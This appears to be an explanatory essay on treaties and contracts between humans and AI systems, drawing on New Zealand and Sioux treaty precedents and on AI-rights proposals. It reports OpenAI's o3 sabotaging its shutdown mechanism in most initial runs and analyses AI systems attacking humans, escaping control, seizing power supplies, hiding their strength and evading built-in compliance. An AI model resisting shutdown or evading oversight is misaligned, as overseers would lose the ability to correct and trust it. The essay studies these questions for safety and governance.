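The parties could instead hold a review whenever a measured quantity passed a threshold, such as each doubling of the digital population. New Zealand's relativity clauses use a measured threshold, and the parties have needed arbitration over what to count. A head count of digital minds would be much easier to manipulate:

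- A developer could avoid a review by suspending copies on the day of the count, moving them abroad, or running fewer minds at higher speed.
- Digital minds that wanted a review could make thousands of short-lived copies to force one.
- Human lawmakers could change the definition of a digital mind so that fewer of them counted.

Computing power would be harder to hide than the number of minds, since it requires chips and electricity, but measuring it would not capture improvements in software. If the same hardware could run three times as many minds each year, the population could grow 243-fold in five years without new chips. The best rule is probably to hold a review when either the number of minds or the computing power doubles, and after two years even if neither has. If the population doubled every month, though, the parties would barely finish one review before the next was due.

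### Who counts as one party?

Negotiators have often disagreed about who could speak for a people, but they could at least count its members. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) explains why AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, are harder to count. An agent can launch copies of itself, combine with agents from other companies, and disappear when the job is done.

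The developer of the AI model Kimi K2.5 says it can direct a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents on one task. If 10,000 people used it that way at once, a million sub-agents would be running, perhaps only for minutes. A count of agents could therefore swing widely, but this does not make any of them a person. Arbel and colleagues take no position on whether AI systems are conscious. They want to hold agents legally responsible, and for that they only need to know which ones act together toward the same goals.

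In one thought experiment, identical twins Anna and Betty live in a world where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins are content as long as either succeeds, Anna will happily confess to Betty's offences and give Betty her assets before a court can seize them. The law therefore has to treat them as two agents when their goals are separate and as one when they share goals. A treaty that penalized a single copy of a digital mind for a breach could fail in the same ways.

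It is hard to tell from behaviour whether copies share goals. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues see this as a sign that some models extend their self-interest to copies. That is possible, but the models were told both things at once and may have been reacting only to the statement that they would never run again.

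Copying would also undermine any rule that required a certain share of signatures. Suppose 100 digital minds vote under a three-fourths rule like the one in the Sioux treaty, and only 40 are in favour. If those 40 make 140 copies of themselves, 180 of 240 are in favour, which is exactly three-fourths.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a mind might have to share its voting power with its copies. If 40 of 100 voters copied themselves, they and their copies would still have 40 votes out of 100. The rule would remove the reason to make copies before a vote, but it would be harsh on copies that went on to live separate lives, since each would have 1/1,024 of a vote after ten doublings.

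Payments raise a similar difficulty. Paying each mind a set sum, like the $4 annuity under the Robinson Treaties, would reward copying, since every copy would bring another payment. If the total were fixed instead and the population doubled every year, each mind's share would fall to 1/32 of its original size after five years.

### Who can sign for copies made later?

Treaties between human peoples bind members born later because the parties are the peoples themselves. An exact digital copy of a signer would have a closer connection to the signing than a grandchild does, since it would remember agreeing. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might share rights and responsibilities, much as a person today is responsible for what they did last year.

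This is plausible for a copy made soon after the signing. It is less plausible if a developer has since retrained the copy, and there is no accepted rule for how much an agent can change and still be the same one. Many later minds would not be copies of the signatories. Shulman and Bostrom's 2020 paper predicts economic pressure to erase obsolete minds and use the hardware for newer ones, so the signatories might all have stopped running within a few years.

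The digital side would need a lasting body, like a tribe or a state, to hold its rights and duties. Even then, a new generation of minds could reasonably ask why it should keep a promise that a different kind of mind had made. Humans, conversely, would worry that a developer could escape a treaty by replacing every mind that had signed it.

### Can a developer design the other side's consent?

The commissioners of 1876 needed threats to get Sioux signatures, but a developer might be able to create digital minds that want to accept its terms.

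Shulman and Bostrom consider designing digital minds' preferences as a way to protect humans. If most digital minds sincerely wanted to preserve human property and privileges, humans could be safe even when vastly outnumbered. Many people would object to engineering a child's preferences this way. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a developer has to give a digital mind some preferences, because there may be no natural default, and that the mind might not have deeper desires that the design would suppress. Their argument makes designed preferences easier to defend, but it does not make the resulting consent good evidence that the terms are fair.

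In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman accept that informed consent cannot reliably protect digital minds when someone has engineered that consent. An unusually compliant mind could copy itself to meet demand until its copies formed a huge exploited underclass that had agreed to everything. Bostrom and Shulman would avoid creating minds that were likely to be miserable, even if those minds approved of being created. Anyone reviewing a treaty would therefore have to consider how digital minds were faring as well as what they said they wanted. That would be difficult while experts disagreed about whether digital minds felt anything.

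The developer's interests might also differ from those of both parties. The Crown has some say over who negotiates for a Māori tribe, but a developer could go further and shape what digital negotiators wanted, or mass-produce voters who supported the company. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that societies would have to regulate the creation of digital minds or give up the rule of one person, one vote.

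## Proposals for binding agreements between humans and AI systems

Under current law, an AI system is its creator's property. It cannot own anything, make an enforceable contract or sue, and its owner can delete or retrain it at will. A promise to an AI system therefore has even less legal backing than the promises to the Sioux had, since the Sioux could ask Congress for permission to sue.

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) makes the most detailed proposal for changing this. The proposal would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue over injuries, all of which corporations already have. Its aim is to protect humans, and the argument for it does not depend on whether AI systems feel anything.

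### Why both sides would attack

Salib and Goldstein's model has two players, humans and AI systems. As in Goldstein's paper on war, the AI systems have goals that conflict with those of humans and roughly human-level power. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so humans attack an AI system if they shut it down for good or retrain it. Its developer has a commercial reason to do so, because a system that shares 40% of the company's goals is worth much less to it than a replacement that shares 80%.

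| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI systems ignore | AI systems 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI systems get a payoff of 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by ignoring them. If humans are peaceful, the AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. Attacking is better for them either way, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and end with 1,000, although both could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

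The result depends on how much a surprise attack is worth. If such an attack brought the attacker only 2,500, each side would do better to leave a peaceful opponent alone. Salib and Goldstein accept that other models are possible, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening AI systems with punishment would not help, because they would already expect humans to shut them down. A right not to be shut down would help only in some cases. Humans could still make the AI systems work for them, and the two sides would in effect divide the 5,000 that humans could otherwise have taken. The AI systems would need more than 1,000 to prefer work to war. Humans would need more than 3,000. Otherwise they would rather leave the AI systems alone, and the AI systems would then attack. The right can therefore prevent war only if the total exceeds 4,000. Whatever the AI systems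 gained from it would also come out of humans' share, which would tempt humans to revoke it later.

### How trade is meant to change the game

Salib and Goldstein propose letting humans and AI systems trade with each other. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. In their model, each completed trade gives each side a payoff of 3, and a court makes anyone who cheats pay damages. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a surprise attack, and they can keep trading.

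"AI Rights for Human Safety" argues that a contract against war would not work, since a successful attack might leave no court to hear the case and nobody to bring it. Under this proposal, courts would protect only small trades between humans and AI systems, and the prospect of more trades would keep the peace. AI systems would also need property rights, so that nobody could confiscate their earnings, and the right to sue, so that nobody could get better terms by threatening to damage them.

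Under this proposal, the parties to a contract could change its terms by agreement. Human judges would decide whether someone had broken it, and the usual remedy would be money. But a human legislature could repeal the rights themselves. Salib and Goldstein rely on humans wanting to keep the trade. This incentive is a weaker safeguard than entrenchment, but it does not depend on goodwill.

Discounting, the preference for getting things sooner, weakens the model's result more than Salib and Goldstein suggest. The model ignores it, and they write that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if each side values a gain 5% less for every round it has to wait, even an endless series of gains of 3 is worth only 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60. Each trade would have to bring more than 250 to beat a surprise attack. The same calculation applies if there is a 5% chance each round that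 the relationship will end. Trade can therefore keep the peace only if it is large or frequent, and if both sides expect it to last.

Even very profitable trade does not make peace certain, because a side that expects an attack should still attack first. If peaceful trade is worth 10,000 to each side, keeping the peace is the better choice for a side that thinks the other is at least one-sixth likely to do the same. If trade is worth 6,000, that likelihood must be at least one-half. Salib and Goldstein hope that passing a law on AI rights would itself show that humans intended to cooperate.

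These proposals would withhold some rights that humans have. An AI system with a right to improve itself or copy itself freely could upset the balance of power, and one with full privacy could hide how strong it had become. Courts could also refuse to enforce an AI system's contracts if the system used its wealth to become more dangerous to humans.

### Promises to present AI systems

Legislatures may take many years to pass such laws, if they ever do. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) outlines a way to make deals under existing law. An AI system would agree to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and humans would pay it afterwards. Since the system cannot enforce a contract, its developer would sign one with several named people who had promised to use the money on the system's behalf. If the developer refused to pay, those people could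 sue.

The AI system would have no legal remedy if the guarantors kept the money. Nardo now thinks that most of the credibility would come from the character of particular people rather than from legal mechanisms. In a reply to the proposal, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, suggests a foundation whose trustees would represent AI systems' interests, though he admits that the law is not set up for this. Another commenter suggests having an independent agent hold the money while the guarantors judge only whether the AI system has kept its side. That would remove the guarantors' temptation to keep the payment, but the developer would have to put up the money upfront.

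The payment only has to make cooperation better than the alternative. Suppose an AI system values following instructions at 5 and escaping human control at 100, and has a 10% chance of escaping if it tries. Trying is then worth 10. Promising it a payment worth 8 on top of the 5 would make cooperation the better choice if the system thought humans were more than 62.5% likely to pay. If its chance of escape rose to 20%, trying would be worth 20, and even a certain payment of 8 would be too small. Nardo accepts this limit and has in mind systems that could not reliably overpower humans.

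A record of kept promises could raise an AI system's estimate of the chance that humans will pay. Nardo would be happy to give $100 to a malaria charity at the request of Claude, an AI model, as part of a test of such deals. Later models might learn about such payments from their training data. But Nardo would not give AI systems control of large resources until humans were very secure against catastrophe. This is sensible for humans, but it puts the AI system in much the same position as a people that ceded land for annuities, because both do their part first and then wait for payment.

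Other replies raise more serious difficulties. A developer controls almost everything a model sees, so the model may be unable to tell a real contract from a fake one. Letting it browse the internet and hold video calls freely could make it more confident, but would also make it harder to monitor. Stephen Fowler, another commenter, worries that an AI system could exploit researchers who felt they owed it something, and that individual researchers might start negotiating on their own. This is a good reason for one public body to make the promises. Nardo also agrees that present systems lack the lasting identity and intentions that a multi-year deal seems to require.

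### What companies have promised

Companies' actual promises are much more modest. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a developer who keeps them can run the model again. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences it expressed about future models, but did not commit to acting on those preferences.

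Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of retired models, which makes retirement reversible. That matters if being shut down turns out to harm a model. But Anthropic can change this promise without anyone else's agreement. Claude cannot sue over a breach, and nobody outside the company is responsible for checking that the weights still exist. A regulator might act if the company misled its customers, but that would protect the customers rather than Claude. It is also largely unclear from the promise what would happen to the weights if Anthropic closed. The promise would be more secure if an independent trust held a copy under a contract, although each extra copy would increase the risk of theft.

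### Personhood as a bundle

A legislature that wanted to go further could give an AI system a legal status between that of a human and that of a thing. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can assign separately. An AI system might be able to make contracts and pay fines without being able to vote. Societies would decide which rights and duties were useful in each case, without first settling whether the system was conscious.

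Leibo and colleagues' examples include ships and a river. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for harm it has caused, which is useful when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it harmed someone, a court could seize its money or halt its software.

New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 as part of a settlement with the Māori of the river. The Crown and the tribes each nominate one person to speak for it. The river's legal personhood mainly creates duties towards the river, whereas a ship's makes the ship answerable for harm.

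A bundle is easy to adapt, but the society that grants it can also take parts of it away. In the ship example, human courts judge the breach and the injured person gets money from the AI agent, but the agent has no remedy if humans break a promise to it. The penalty may not deter the agent either, since losing money matters only to an agent that could otherwise have kept it. Duties of this kind probably need to come with some of the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose.

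Two papers from late 2026 disagree in effect about how strong those rights should be. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" that would give AI systems inalienable ownership of their weights and of the computing resources they need to exist, which it compares to a human's right to bodily integrity. AI systems would stay loyal to the contract partly because it would protect them from each other. This is plausible while several systems are about equally strong, but a system that could defeat all the others would not need the protection. If courts took "inalienable" literally, they could not seize those computing resources as a penalty.

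*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI rights need not prevent humans from shutting down a dangerous system. Human rights often conflict, and courts resolve the conflicts by weighing the rights against each other and following a fair procedure. Canadian treaty rights are similar, since a government can infringe one if it can justify doing so in court. Balancing rights this way seems more workable than giving AI systems an absolute right to keep running. But in an emergency humans would have to act before any hearing, so a later ruling for the AI system would be of little use unless someone had kept its weights.

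### The objection from broken promises

All these proposals assume that an AI system might keep its side of a bargain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans, would not. Their argument appears in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a bargain made while an AI system is still weak enough to shut down. Humans let it grow into a superintelligence, and in return it promises them a good future with a significant share of the universe's resources.

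They first ask whether a superintelligence would keep its word out of honour. Humans evolved in groups whose members dealt with each other repeatedly, so a reputation for honesty was valuable. Evolution could not easily produce people who kept only the promises that benefited them, so humans evolved a general dislike of cheating. Training would probably not produce the same instinct in an AI system. Even if it produced some preference for keeping promises, a superintelligence might satisfy that preference in a way that was useless to humans.

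People tend to stop honouring agreements when they become much stronger than the other side. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Europeans who made treaties with Native Americans and drove them off the land once they could no longer resist. People often cooperate when they expect to meet again, because the other side can punish them next time. The Europeans no longer expected such punishment. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some Europeans mostly kept their treaties, and that some rulers rewarded foreign supporters generously.

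A superintelligence without honour would need a practical reason to keep its side of an agreement, and humans could no longer punish it for breaking its word. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that having the AI system bind itself in advance, while it is weaker, would not solve this, because humans could not tell a real commitment from a false or mistaken one. They compare this to buying a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer who cannot tell the difference should pay only if at least 80% of the cars on offer work, and a clever seller will offer that buyer the broken ones. The AI system could offer tools for examining its mind, but humans would not know whether they could trust the tools either.

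The weaker system might also be sincere but unable to make promises for the system it will become. Yudkowsky and Soares cautiously compare it to a four-year-old making a promise on behalf of the adult they will become. They accept that weaker systems may keep their deals.

They also accept that binding deals are possible between minds that can read each other. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where they work, researchers wrote simple programs that could examine each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate. One, called FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots always cooperate, even if their code is written differently. Humans cannot read an AI system's mind well enough to prove that it will cooperate.

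The objection does not excuse humans who break promises to AI systems. In 2024 some people promised ChatGPT $2,000 that they never intended to pay, because such promises sometimes got more thorough answers. Yudkowsky and Soares think this was wrong even though they doubt that ChatGPT is sentient. False promises also undermine the kind of record Nardo wants.

### The reply from mutual gains

Salib and Goldstein expect humans and AI systems to keep trading as long as trade is worth more than conquest, even if the AI systems are not honourable. They think this could continue long after AI systems become better than humans at everything.

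Their reason is comparative advantage. Suppose a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she hires an accountant who takes an hour but charges only $300. In the same way, an AI system might pay humans to maintain its servers so that it could use all its computing power for something it valued more.

An agreement based on trade works only if the resource the AI system lacks most is one that humans do not need. Humans can live without advanced computer chips, so a system that was short of chips could offer them energy or medicine in trade. If it was short of energy, keeping humans alive would use up energy it needed. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply.

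The land treaties resemble the case of energy. Early settlers in New Zealand and Washington Territory relied on Indigenous people for food, but also wanted the land those people needed to survive. Salib and Goldstein cite good evidence that trade reduces conflict between human groups, including less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded. That evidence is weaker for cases where one partner wants the resources the other needs to survive.

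The two arguments also assume different balances of power. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with a superintelligence that humans cannot harm. Salib and Goldstein are concerned with systems that could lose a war, or could win only with heavy losses. Both pairs agree that trade would not restrain a system that could win easily and needed nothing from humans. So they disagree mainly about how long AI systems will be able to fight a war but not win it easily, and whether a deal made during that period would still matter afterwards.

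On the second point, Yudkowsky and Soares have the stronger case. Salib and Goldstein's own model requires trade with no fixed end, because a side that knew which trade was the last would lose no future trade by attacking. If humans expect AI systems to leave the middle range soon, the systems may expect this too and act on it. Short deals that both sides complete while each can still hurt the other are more credible than a promise to share the universe later.

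### Can compliance be built in or checked?

Promises would be easier to trust if an AI system could not break them. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article about agreements between states, proposes AI agents that follow their government's instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. Two countries that had agreed not to attack each other's power grids could each use agents that refused orders to attack them. The hope is that each country could verify how the other's agents worked without monitoring everything they did, which might expose military secrets.

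The states would remain the parties and could amend the treaty together. An agent would itself interpret the text before acting, under either the ordinary rules of international law or special rules, with an arbitration body to decide disputes. If an agent broke the treaty, the state that used the agent would be responsible. The article rejects legal personhood for the agents as unnecessary and possibly harmful. It also treats the proposal's technical feasibility as unsettled, and its concerns include the possibility that agents might exploit loopholes in a treaty.

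The idea applies best to the human side of an agreement. A government could use a treaty-following agent to calculate and send the payments it owed to an AI system, or to a human people. Such an agent would not have overlooked the Robinson annuity for almost 150 years. But ministers could replace or retrain the agent unless doing so required the other side's consent, and a legislature could still change the law.

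Building compliance into the technology carries over less well to the AI side. In the article, a government builds the limits into its own tools, and another government of roughly similar ability checks them. If humans built compliance into an AI system that was itself a party, they would be controlling it and would have little need for its promise. The control would last only until the system learned to get around it or built a successor without it. Humans would also have to inspect a mind that might hide things better than they could find them.

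*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* considers how AI systems might check each other, and finds problems with every method. A complete copy of an AI system's weights may not reveal its plans, just as mapping all 302 neurons of a small worm has not enabled researchers to explain most of its behaviour. A system could also make itself easy to inspect after secretly making arrangements elsewhere. The parties could build a much more capable arbitrator together, but this would be expensive, and humans would have trouble checking it.

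Trust could also pass through intermediaries. If humans can assess system B, and B can assess system C, humans might rely on B's judgment of C. But each link adds a chance of error. If each assessment is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, both are right only 81% of the time. B might also have reasons to side with C.

Until inspection improves, agreements will have to rely on terms that outsiders can check without knowing either side's intentions. An AI system could promise to stay within a measured limit on computing power. Humans could promise to deposit a payment with a third party by a certain date. Neither promise would show what the side making it intended to do once it no longer needed the agreement.
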